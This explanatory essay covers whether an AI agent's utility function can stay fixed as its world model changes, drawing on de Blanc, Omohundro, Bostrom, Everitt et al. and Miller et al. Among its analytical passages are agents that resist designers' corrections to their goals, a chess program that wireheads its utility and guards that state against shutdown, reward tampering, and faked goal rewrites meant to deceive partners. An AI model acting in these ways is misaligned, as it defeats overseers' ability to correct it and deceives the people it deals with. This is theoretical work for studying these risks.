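# Can an AI's utility function stay fixed while its world model changes?

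## What it means to keep a utility function fixed

A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe or judge people's choices, and AI researchers also use them to specify what a machine should bring about. An artificial agent with a utility function must predict what its actions will lead to, and those predictions change as it learns. People disagree about whether the utility function can stay the same while this happens. Some of the disagreement is substantive, but some arises because people mean different things by "the same".

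### The formula

An agent's world model is the part that makes predictions. It may be a hand-written table of probabilities, a physics simulator or a trained neural network. A world model's ontology is the set of states or kinds of thing it works with, which might be atoms in one model, quantum fields in another, and streets and parcels in a third. The utility function, U, assigns numbers to outcomes described in such terms.

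An agent seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lays out in detail, deals with this by averaging:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × U(s)

The expected utility of an action a is the sum, over all outcomes s, of the probability of s if the agent does a multiplied by the utility of s. According to the theory, the agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility. Only P, not U, comes from the current world model. Most contemporary theorists read utility as a measure of preference rather than of pleasure, so a machine can have a utility function without feeling anything.

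A utility function assigns utilities to outcomes, and an act gets its value from the outcomes the agent expects it to lead to. The encyclopedia calls outcomes the objects of non-instrumental preferences and acts the objects of instrumental ones. An agent's ranking of acts can therefore change whenever its expectations do.

### A delivery robot and the rain

For example, a robot might carry parcels between two buildings by an outdoor or an indoor route. Its utility function assigns 1 to a dry parcel at the destination, 0.4 to a wet one, and 0 to no parcel. On the outdoor route the parcel always arrives, but it gets wet if it rains. On the indoor route it arrives dry with probability 0.9 and otherwise doesn't arrive, for instance because a door is locked.

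With a 10% chance of rain, the outdoor route is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. The indoor route is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 whatever the weather, so the robot goes outdoors. When the forecast worsens to a 50% chance of rain, the outdoor route drops to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, the indoor route stays at 0.9, and the robot goes indoors. The two routes are worth the same when the chance of rain is one in six, and above that the robot goes indoors.

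The three entries in U are unchanged, though someone who saw only the robot's movements might conclude that it had come to dislike the outdoors. The robot changed its route because of those entries, and with a different U, the same forecast might have made no difference. "Go outdoors" was a subgoal, and subgoals are supposed to change. Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals in light of new information in order to attain its final goals.

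### Beliefs, ontologies and utilities

The worsening forecast is a case of belief change. It changed the model's probabilities but not its ontology, since the model included rain, routes and parcels both before and after the forecast.

Belief changes can be much more drastic than this. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, an economic theory of how decision makers respond to things they had not thought of, Karni and Vierø (2010) give the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. The mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water, but the doctors did not suspect a link between the bowls and the disease. Ordinary Bayesian learning can never raise the probability of a link from zero, so Karni and Vierø add a rule that makes room for the new possibility by scaling down the probabilities of all the old ones in proportion. If the robot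 gave odds of nine to one against rain and must now set aside 20% for something it had ruled out, the old probabilities shrink from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.72 and 0.08, which are still nine to one. The rule does not determine the 20%. Although the doctors' beliefs changed drastically, they did not need to change what they wanted for their patients.

An ontology change is different because it enlarges or replaces the set of states itself. Some enlargements are harmless. Karni and Vierø give the example of option trading, which gave investors new ways to gain or lose money, outcomes that everyone already knew how to value. If the robot discovers a covered walkway on the roof, it has a third route to consider, but the parcel will still arrive dry, wet or not at all, and U already assigns a value to each of those outcomes.

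New outcomes are different because the table of utilities has no entries for them. In Karni and Vierø's account, Columbus could consider drowning, turning back, losing ships and reaching India before he sailed, but not finding a new continent, because he had not thought of it as a possibility. For the robot, a new outcome might be a parcel that arrives dry but opened. Once that outcome has a probability above zero, the formula includes U(opened), which is not in the table, so the whole sum is undefined.

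Karni and Vierø prove that, under their axioms, the enlarged utility function agrees with the old one on every old outcome, so the values 1, 0.4 and 0 stay the same. U can therefore grow and still stay fixed in a useful sense. But much of the result comes from an axiom requiring that the agent's ranking of gambles over familiar outcomes not depend on what else it has become aware of. An agent that valued wet parcels differently after encountering opened ones would violate this axiom. The theorem also doesn't determine the utility of the new outcome.

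The problem is worse when a new ontology replaces the old one outright. Suppose engineers fit the robot with a better perception system, which represents each parcel as a map of several thousand moisture readings and has no category "dry". The robot now predicts water damage far more accurately, but U assigns no value to any of the outcomes it predicts. De Blanc (2011) named this problem an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He treats a goal as a utility function over the states of the agent's ontology, so the agent cannot evaluate anything in a new ontology until it has translated the goal.

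Goal translation means working out what an old utility function implies about the states of a new ontology. *Ontology identification*, a reference article on the problem, calls it utility rebinding. The robot could count a parcel as dry if its average reading is low enough, but the old table doesn't specify how low, or whether a box with one soaked corner and a perfectly dry book inside counts as dry, because these questions could not come up in the old ontology. This makes ontology change harder to handle than belief change. After a belief change, the agent has every number it needs and only has to redo the sum, but after an ontology change some of the numbers do not exist, and the old numbers alone may not determine what they should be. One could forbid the agent to change its ontology, but de Blanc objects that such an agent would not be very powerful.

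That leaves changes in U itself. Say the chance of rain is 15% and stays there. With a wet parcel at 0.4, the outdoor route is worth 0.91 and the robot takes it. A technician then lowers the entry for a wet parcel to 0.2, the outdoor route falls to 0.88, and the robot goes indoors. To a bystander this looks just like the response to a worse forecast. Nor does it settle the matter that new information came in shortly before the switch. A corrupted weather bulletin might overwrite the 0.4 in the robot's memory, and the bulletin would then have changed U without containing any evidence about how bad wet parcels are. (An agent able to rewrite its own U would usually have a reason to leave it alone, as Bostrom argues, since a future self with other goals would do less for the present ones.)

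Theories of choice differ in how many of these changes they allow. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, examines the proposal that fixed, universal tastes are enough to explain behaviour in general. His strictest model attributes every preference change to new information. The second also allows prior beliefs to change, and the third adds changes in fundamental desires, which correspond to changes in U. None of the models lets the set of possibilities vary, so the robot with the moisture maps doesn't fit any of them well.

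### Three senses of "fixed"

When someone claims that an agent's goal stayed fixed, they may mean that the formula stayed the same, so the same rule still assigns the same numbers to the same descriptions. However, multiplying each of the robot's entries by 100 and adding 5, which gives 105, 45 and 5, leaves its choices exactly as they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant cannot alter the theory's verdicts, so it makes sense to count the rescaled function as the old one.

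Keeping outcomes in the same order is not enough to keep a utility function fixed, though. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain assigns a utility of 10 to being dry and unencumbered, 5 to being dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has a higher expected utility than leaving it at home, 5 compared with 4. If the utilities change to 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4, so the walker has a different utility function.

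Keeping a utility function fixed can also mean that the goal keeps its referent, the thing in the world that the goal is about, as opposed to the agent's representation of it. Either the formula or the referent can change while the other stays the same. If an update to the robot's object recogniser makes it class empty cartons as parcels, the formula U is unchanged and still gives 1 to a dry parcel, but the robot will deliver empty cartons. In the moisture-map example, a good translation would rewrite every line of the formula, but the robot would still pursue dry parcels at the other building.

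An easy way to keep the formula fixed is to define U over the agent's raw sensory input, such as a robot's camera images. De Blanc points out that the possible sequences of input stay the same however the agent's theory of their causes changes. He is still dissatisfied with the idea, because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment, and sensory input is only a stand-in for those effects.

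The remaining sense is that behaviour stays the same, which is a poor test of a stable goal. The robot changed its route when the forecast changed because U stayed the same. If it had kept to the outdoor route at a 50% chance of rain, its expected utility would have been 0.7 when 0.9 was available indoors. Behaviour can also stay the same while U changes. If the utility of a wet parcel rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and the chance of rain is still 50%, the outdoor route is worth only 0.85, so the robot still takes the indoor route.

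An observer can infer an agent's utilities from its behaviour if the observer knows what the agent believes and can vary those beliefs. Given the other numbers, a robot that switches routes at a one-in-six chance of rain must value a wet parcel at 0.4, and one that switches at one in eight must value it at 0.2. But the observer must also know the agent's world model and the ontology it uses, and may know neither if the system learned both for itself.

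### Two opposed arguments

Much writing on advanced AI starts from what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, so it leaves open whether an agent will keep its initial goal after years of learning, and whether that goal accurately represented what its designers wanted. There is an argument for pessimism on each point.

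According to the value-drift argument, the goal cannot stay fixed. Value drift is a change over time in what an agent actually pursues, whether or not anyone intended it. On this argument, a goal has meaning only in terms of the agent's picture of the world, so when learning revises that picture, it also revises what the goal means, even if the wording stays the same. In *Fully autonomous AI*, the philosopher Totschnig (2019) similarly argues that an AI that develops a general understanding of the world and of itself may well change its final goal along the way.

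In the Goodhart-style argument, the goal stays fixed, and that is the source of the danger. Designers nearly always specify a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it hard. An agent that learns more optimises harder, so its unchanging goal stops matching what its designers meant. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that greater ability to achieve a given goal makes a mismatch with human intentions more likely. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a formal version, in which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy took an astronomical number of bits to specify, while an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can still improve on the present state of affairs.

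## An agent that can rewrite its own utility function

In the delivery robot's case, a technician edited the utility function. A capable enough agent might be able to edit its own, for instance by changing its source code. This would change U itself, because the same outcomes would get different numbers even if the agent had learned nothing new. The main argument in the literature is that an agent that could do this would usually choose not to.

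### The goal-preservation argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Rewriting U is an action, and an agent evaluates its actions with the U it has when it chooses. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro considers what would happen if a book-loving agent adopted the goal of burning books at a malicious arsonist's suggestion. It would then work against everything it used to value, so it has a strong reason to reject the suggestion. The chess robot in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) resists even a milder change, an attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

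Bostrom calls keeping one's final goals unchanged "goal-content integrity." He counts it among the instrumental goals that would help with almost any final goal, and considers it in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy is deleted, as long as the remaining copies pursue the same goal. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to keep that goal even if it isn't attached to the goal itself, because a future self that wants paperclips is more likely to produce them.

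Suppose an agent's utility function, U, counts paperclips, and the agent will make 100 of them if it keeps U. It could instead install a new function, U′, that assigns 1,000 to every outcome. It would then have no reason to make paperclips, so suppose it makes none. An agent that judges both options by its current U will refuse to switch, because keeping U scores 100 and switching scores 0. An agent that judges each option by the function it would have afterwards will switch, because keeping U still scores 100 but switching scores 1,000.

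The 1,000 also can't be meaningfully compared with the 100, because the two numbers come from unrelated scales. Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the preferences it expresses, so a function that assigns 1,000 to everything is equivalent to one that assigns 0 to everything, and neither expresses any preferences.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Whether an agent refuses depends on how its designers have set up the calculation. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove this in a model where an agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns a percept, meaning whatever the agent observes next. Each action has two parts, something the agent does in the world and a choice of utility function for the next step. Keeping the present function is always one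 of the choices. The agent scores an action a by

Q(a) = E[u + γ × V]

Here u is the utility of the history up to the next percept, and V is the value of everything after that. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. E is the average over the percepts that the agent's world model predicts. The paper compares three agents that differ in the utility function they use to score the future and in the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that they expect to follow later.

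| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects later actions to come from | Keep U | Switch to U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | either policy | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ignorant | its current utility function | its current policy | 100 | 100 |
| Realistic | its current utility function | the policy it will have then | 100 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is an optimal policy for such an agent. Utilities in their model run from 0 to 1 per step, so the change gives the agent a total of 1/(1 − γ), the maximum possible, which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Their example is a chess program that submits its moves as text and discovers a bug in the interface that lets it send a command resetting its utility function to a constant 1. After that, it only has to make sure that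 nobody changes the function back. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving in that state, which could make it hard to stop, though it might instead be indifferent to being shut down.

The ignorant agent uses the right utility function but makes a bad prediction. It assumes that its current policy will still choose its actions after the switch, so it expects to keep making paperclips. Both options score 100, so it may take either, and if it switches, it will make no paperclips. Designers who assume that an agent's actions can affect only the outside world will typically build this kind of agent.

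The realistic agent foresees that its modified self would stop making paperclips, and it measures the loss by its current U. The central theorem is that if this agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic score, every later policy it adopts will also be optimal by the original U, at least in the situations it actually reaches.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act worse after some percept. The world model gives every percept a probability above zero, so installing this successor scores strictly lower than leaving the policy alone, and the agent doesn't install it. The next version is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to the one after it.

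The agent can still modify itself in harmless ways, for example by adopting faster code that behaves identically. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had proved that an agent would not modify itself, but only by requiring that any modification strictly increase value. Everitt and colleagues remove this requirement, so their agent can break ties in any way and will still never install a worse successor.

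The paper acknowledges that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since the realistic score is the expected value of the original U. The assumptions are more informative, and three of them matter for the exceptions below. The agent knows what each rewrite will do. It can pair any action in the world with any choice of utility function. Its rewrites affect percepts and utilities only through what it then does in the world, a condition the paper calls modification-independence.

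Even where the theorem holds, its result isn't always welcome. If the designers specified U badly and try to correct it, the realistic agent will resist. If they intended the utility function itself to change as the agent learned, the agent would have a reason to turn itself into one that no longer learns. (An agent that is uncertain about a single unchanging goal is a different design.)

### Whether rationality requires it

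Some philosophers doubt that an agent has to judge a rewrite by its current goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can abandon its goal without ever failing to take the means to a goal it has. On their view, the agent takes those means while it has the goal, and rationality no longer requires them once the goal is gone.

A critic on the forum LessWrong simplified one of Southan and colleagues' examples to clarify the disagreement. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer wants to finish the wall, so she leaves it unfinished. The critic argues that Marian is irrational on the first day, because she still wants a blue wall but declines a step she knows is necessary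 to get one. Southan and colleagues reply that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid an agent from setting itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes.

For an agent that maximises expected utility over its whole future, the critic is right. When it calculates expected utility today, it counts the paperclips that never get made as a loss, whatever it would think of them tomorrow. But the objection does show that evaluating the future this way assumes more about the agent than that it has a goal. Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. They argue only that dropping it is not irrational, and do not predict that AI systems will do so.

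In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about an agent's desires, draws them at random from all possible desires, and asks what a rational agent would probably choose. Gallow's analysis directly supports only one of the instrumental goals Bostrom proposed, the preservation of desires, and the support is modest. It makes goal-preserving choices more likely than some alternatives, without making them more likely than not.

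Gallow also describes a case in which an agent serves its goal by changing it. The agent wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes it want only to press the left one. With three presses to go, it gets two left presses if it starts on the left and only one if it starts on the right, so it should press left and let its goal change. Gallow's agent can't press the left button without changing its goal, whereas an agent in Everitt and colleagues' model could press it and keep its utility function.

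### When a rewrite pays by the old U

Omohundro recognises three exceptions to goal preservation, all of which arise because a utility function has a physical form. In the first, the utility function refers to itself. An agent might value the total time for which its stored utility function equals zero, and the best way to increase that time is to change the stored function. Few designers would want such a system, but Bostrom gives a more natural example of an agent whose final goal is to become an agent motivated by compassion. In the second, storing the utility function takes a lot of resources, so the agent deletes parts it never expects to use.

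The third exception involves other agents. An agent may deter an attack if others can see that it has come to value revenge, even when revenge would harm it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) extends this to promises, bargaining and blackmail. It argues that an agent will want to change U if and only if it expects the change to leave it better off by its current U. In most cases, this also requires the agent to care how others treat it and others to be able to see at least part of its utility function.

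Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can sometimes do better by its current utility function, U, by rewriting it. This seems paradoxical, because the agent could presumably adopt any better behaviour and keep U, but sometimes the rewrite is itself part of the better behaviour. In their example, a villain with a brain scanner threatens to shoot you and destroy everything you value unless you change your utility function. Acting as if you had changed it won't help, because the scanner would reveal the truth.

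Promises can give an agent a similar reason to rewrite its utility function. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can make 100 paperclips alone, or 150 with Alice's wire, and it promises to pay her the equivalent of 20 paperclips once she hands the wire over. With its original U, it would not pay after getting the wire, because paying would reduce its total from 150 to 130. Alice can predict this, so she keeps her wire and the agent makes 100. If the agent first adds a heavy penalty for broken promises to its utility function, and Alice can see the change, she hands over the wire, the agent pays her, and it makes 130. The rewrite therefore scores higher under the original U, by 130 to 100.

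An agent might instead reassure partners through a reputation for keeping promises, without rewriting U. Miller and colleagues point out that reputation is worth less to an agent that can rewrite itself, because after cheating one partner it could modify U to reassure the next.

In these cases, the old U still judges the change, as the goal-preservation argument assumes, but the argument's conclusion that the agent will refuse is wrong. The cases don't contradict Everitt and colleagues' theorem, because it assumes modification-independence, which rules out responses like Alice's that depend on the rewrite itself. An agent so powerful that nobody else's reaction matters to it would have no reason of this kind to change U. But Miller and colleagues think that agents among many equally powerful rivals might give up nearly all of their original goals and converge on similar utility functions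 suited to survival.

They take this as evidence against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which says that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in every environment. It is not evidence against a weaker form, which says that each combination is possible in some environment.

Not all such rewrites make an agent more cooperative. A paperclip maximiser that expects enemies could publicly give itself an intense dislike of green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, and these count as much as any others under its original U. A fake rewrite would also often score higher under the original U than a real one. If the agent could convince Alice and then keep the payment, it would have 150 paperclips instead of 130. Miller and colleagues therefore expect other agents to demand evidence that is hard to fake. An agent might hide a program that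 restores the old U later, but the rewritten agent would have a reason to find and remove it.

A series of rewrites can also end badly under the original U, even if the agent approves each one. In another of their scenarios, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each builds trust by adopting a utility function that values paperclips and thumbtacks equally. Suppose the paperclip maximiser would have made 100 paperclips alone and expects the alliance to produce 120 paperclips and 120 thumbtacks. It approves the rewrite because its original U counts only the paperclips, and 120 is more than 100.

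Then a powerful third agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, threatens war unless the other two adopt its values. If war would leave 40 of each product and submission would leave 200 thumbtacks and no paperclips, war scores 40 under the shared utility function and submission scores 100. The former paperclip maximiser therefore gives in and becomes an enemy of paperclips, even though war scores 40 under its original U and submission scores 0. To guard against this, the agent could have required in the first rewrite that any later change also be an improvement under the original U.

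### Rewrites by mistake

All the rewrites so far were deliberate, and the agent knew what they would do. But because a world model is never perfect, an agent may also lose its utility function through an action it chose for other reasons. The action may not look like self-modification. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer.

Suppose the paperclip maximiser finds a software patch that would raise its output from 100 to 110 paperclips. It thinks there is a 5% chance that the patch will corrupt U, in which case it will make none. Its expected output with the patch is 0.95 × 110 = 104.5 paperclips, which is more than 100, so it installs the patch. If the true risk is 50%, the expected output is only 55, and the agent has made a serious mistake by its own standards. It judged the patch by its current U, and the error was in P.

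Even with an accurate model, the agent would accept any risk below one in eleven of losing everything in exchange for a tenth more output. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to study themselves closely before they change anything, because a subtle change to their goals could do damage for their entire future. That would reduce the risk of a mistake without removing it. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the agent knows the consequences of each rewrite. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing that assumption an important next step.

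Agents may also fall short of the ideal by not maximising. Searching through every option takes time, so a designer might have the agent accept the first plan that scores at least 90. Such an agent could knowingly accept a rewrite that reduced its output from 100 to 95. By the goal-preservation argument, an agent with a poor model has a reason to try to protect U, but U may still change. Even that reason may not be decisive for an agent that settles for a good enough plan.

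### Keeping U and knowing what it means

The argument also assumes that the current U can assign each option a value. This is always true in Everitt and colleagues' model, because their utility functions apply to histories of actions and percepts, so an ontology change can't leave any history without a value. De Blanc considered similar utility functions over raw sensory input.

But the chess program's utility is the reward it receives, a percept that only stands in for winning. Everitt and colleagues warn that their theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard program to get high rewards without winning. The agent's utility function would stay the same. Miller and colleagues say that in similar cases the agent has kept its goal and we were wrong about what that goal was.

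Omohundro's remedy is to define U in terms of what one actually wants to happen in the world. But this definition needs terms like "game", "win" or "dry parcel", which belong to an ontology that the agent may later replace. Bostrom notes the problem in a footnote, where he allows that an agent might change how it represents its goal to carry the goal over into a new ontology. This change also rewrites the utility function, and an agent that wants to preserve its goal should want to get it right.

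The agent can't use the usual test to decide how to translate its utility function, though. The delivery robot with the moisture maps can't use its current U to choose between two translations, because U's table has no entry for the parcels that the translations classify differently.

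## A robot whose corridor turns out to be longer

The delivery robot can't use its old utility function to choose between two translations of that function. De Blanc therefore bases the translation on the old and new models' predictions. If a state in the new model behaves much like a state in the old one, leading to similar places and producing the same sensor readings, it can be given the old state's utility. The procedure doesn't use the agent's goal, so it gives the same translation whatever that goal is.

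### Four locations become five

De Blanc tests the idea on an agent, say a robot, that believes it is in a corridor with four locations, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. The robot can move one step left or right, and if it pushes against the wall at either end, it stays where it is. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 at location 4 and 0 everywhere else. The robot then discovers that the corridor has five locations, labelled A to E.

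De Blanc finds it most plausible that the robot should now stand at E. "Stretching plausibility a bit", he allows that it might stand one step short of the end, at D, because the corridor is longer than expected. D has some merit because, like location 4, it is three steps from the left end. In the old corridor, "at the right end" and "three steps from the left end" described the same place, so there was no need for U to distinguish them.

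Both corridors are what de Blanc calls finite state models. The robot is always in one of a finite number of states, which it doesn't observe directly. Each action moves it to a new state with certain probabilities, and each state produces a sensor reading with certain probabilities. A model therefore consists of a table of transition probabilities, T, for each action and a table of sensor probabilities, A. The actions and the possible readings stay the same when the ontology changes.

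### The map from new states to old

The translation uses a map, φ, from the new states to the old ones. To find the utility of a new state x, the robot looks up which old state it corresponds to and uses that state's utility:

U′(x) = U(φ(x))

De Blanc lets φ map a new state to a probability distribution over old states instead of to a single old state. U(φ(x)) is then the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. A new state that counted as 70% location 4 and 30% location 3 would get a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

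De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their states' labels. If the models have the same structure, so that renaming the states of one would produce the other, φ should match each state with its counterpart. If they have nearly the same structure, φ should be nearly such a matching. The last requirement is the useful one, because an agent has no reason to switch to a relabelled copy of its own model. De Blanc argues that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other.

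To measure how good φ is, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old states to the new, though it may not be an exact inverse. With both maps, each model should be able to simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. For example, we can predict what happens if the robot pushes right from C in two ways. We can use the new model directly, or we can use φ to translate C into old locations, predict the result of the push with the old model, and translate that result back with φ⁻¹. If the maps are good, the two predictions will be close.

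De Blanc measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the direct prediction and q the indirect one, it is

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where the sum is over all possible results i. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical, and infinite if q rules out something that p considers possible. In the corridor, every direct prediction is certain, so the divergence is just ln(1/q), where q is the probability that the indirect prediction gives to the correct result.

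The program looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise the total

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where 0 marks the old model, 1 marks the new one, and x is now an action. The first two terms test how well the old model simulates the new one, and the last two test the reverse. (The formula printed in the paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the sensor terms. Those products don't exist, because the dimensions of the matrices don't match. The paper's text describes the version above.)

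### What the search found

De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small improvements until none was left, a method called hill climbing. This can get stuck at a solution that is only better than its neighbours, and the program did find several of these. De Blanc reports the best result of ten runs, so a better one may exist. Each column shows how φ translates one new location:

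| Old location | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sensor readings determine how the ends of the corridor are matched to locations in the old model. If E counted partly as location 3, the old model would sometimes predict a reading of "neither end" there, when the true reading is always "right end". B, C and D all give the same reading, so the program can tell them apart only by where the robot's moves lead.

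De Blanc works out the translation for only one goal, the right end, but the same table translates any other. Here are three goals, each of which gave a utility of 1 to one old location and 0 to the rest:

| Old goal | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end (location 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second location | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Third location | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

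If the robot's goal was to reach the right end, the translated goal sends it to E, as de Blanc thought it should. The second location has no single counterpart. In the old corridor it was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end, but in the new corridor the first description fits B and the second fits C. The old goal doesn't specify which description mattered. The translation gives full credit to B and about half to C, and it treats the third location the same way, with full credit for D and half for C.

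The half credit can change what the robot does. The robot can't choose to stand still, so it has to move at every step unless it is at an end of the corridor. Suppose it collects utility at each step and its goal is to be at the second location. In the old corridor, it could do no better than spend every other step there, and it didn't matter whether it spent the steps in between at location 1 or location 3. In the new corridor, alternating between B and A gives an average utility of 0.5 per step, while alternating between B and C gives about 0.75. The robot now prefers C to A, although the second location's two neighbours had equal utility under its old goal.

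The 0.503 describes how C fits into a model that the robot no longer believes, and the formula then uses it as if it were an ordinary probability. It is not a belief about where the robot is, since a robot at C may know its location exactly.

De Blanc observes that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is mostly true of the old locations, each of which comes back as itself at least 85% of the time. It is less true of C, which comes back as C only 28% of the time, and as B and as D about 36% of the time each.

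### How far to trust the distance measure

When the robot pushes right from C, the new model predicts that it will end up at D. The indirect prediction gives D a probability of 0.36, so the divergence is ln(1/0.36), or about 1.02. With the published maps, the total divergence over all 27 predictions about moves and sensor readings is about 6.9.

A simpler translation would count C entirely as location 2 and translate location 2 back as B. It gets 23 of the 27 predictions exactly right and four completely wrong. For instance, it predicts that a robot pushing left from C will arrive at A, but the robot would arrive at B. Because the translation gives zero probability to a correct result, its divergence is infinite, and de Blanc's criterion rules it out.

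Another reasonable measure would add up the probability that the indirect predictions give to wrong results. The simple translation scores 4 on this measure, which is better than the published one's score of about 4.6. Under the simple translation, the goal of being at the second location gives full credit to both B and C. But the mirror-image translation, which counts C entirely as location 3, also scores 4, and under that one the same goal gives C no credit. The robot's preferences about C therefore depend on which distance measure its designers chose and, with the second measure, on how it breaks the tie.

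A critic on LessWrong makes this objection in general terms. Translation would be easiest if the new ontology agreed with the old one and only added detail, but past changes in physics have not been like that, so some distortion is unavoidable. One can choose a measure of distortion and minimise it, but the critic asks why that measure should be the right one, and suggests that choosing it is more a matter of preference than of rationality. In the corridor, the objection is convincing for goals about the middle but weaker for goals about the right end, because the robot goes to E under all three translations.

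In an early LessWrong discussion of the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter asks why de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetrical. His criterion tests both directions of simulation, but the direct prediction always comes first in the formula, so the criterion penalizes an indirect prediction severely for ruling out what does happen and much less for allowing what doesn't. Another commenter thinks that a search for specific algorithms is at best premature, because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems.

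### Other objections and limits

A separate LessWrong post raises a small quibble and a big one. The small quibble is that an agent shouldn't need to construct φ, because the evidence that persuades it to adopt a new ontology will usually also show how the new ontology relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with a rule for combining velocities as well as a new limit on them.

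Suppose the robot got its four-location model from a floor plan, and then learns that the plan left out the spot just to the right of the left end. The missing spot is B, so the plan's location 2 is C. A robot that wanted to be at location 2 should now go to C, but de Blanc's map gives C only half credit and sends the robot to B as well. His first requirement, that φ depend only on the structure of the models, rules out using information about how the robot came to be wrong.

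The main objection is that U(φ(x)) is well defined but may not be the utility function the agent would want. Imagine a robot on a line with positions 0 to 9, where U equals the position. It then learns to distinguish ten times as many positions, numbered 0 to 99. If φ converts each new position to an old one by dividing by ten and rounding down, positions 30 to 39 all get a utility of 3, and position 40 gets 4. The robot gains nothing by moving from 30 to 39 but a full point by moving from 39 to 40. A utility that rises smoothly seems closer to the original goal.

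One reply is that de Blanc's φ is probabilistic and so need not produce such jumps. His result partly supports this. If the robot valued locations 1 to 4 at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the translated values of A to E would be 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4. Every step to the right is still an improvement, though the steps into and out of C are worth about half as much as the others.

The post's own solution is to start with a prior over possible utility functions, which might favour smooth, symmetrical or simple ones. The agent would pick the most probable function for which the new positions that make up an old one have the right utility on average. The post calls this prior the agent's "meta-preferences" and says that designers must supply good ones along with a good utility function. If a robot is risk-averse about one resource and then discovers another, its old utility function doesn't determine whether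 it should be risk-averse about the new resource too. According to the post, there is no predetermined right answer. Relying on meta-preferences therefore shifts the problem to the designers, who would have to specify preferences about cases they can't foresee.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, defines it only for finite state models, and says it would take too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if the states are continuous. The moisture-map robot would run into several of these limits, since its new perception system gives it thousands of continuous readings.

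He also questions a distinction the method relies on, between being unsure which model is correct and being unsure which state the world is in within a given model. An alternative would be a single large model in which the designers assign utilities to only some states, and the agent generalises from those to the rest. He expects that in practice designers would give the agent a probability distribution over many ontologies and translate its utility function into all of them before turning it on. The agent would then never meet an ontology without utilities, but the designers would have to specify the possible ontologies in advance, at least as a general family.

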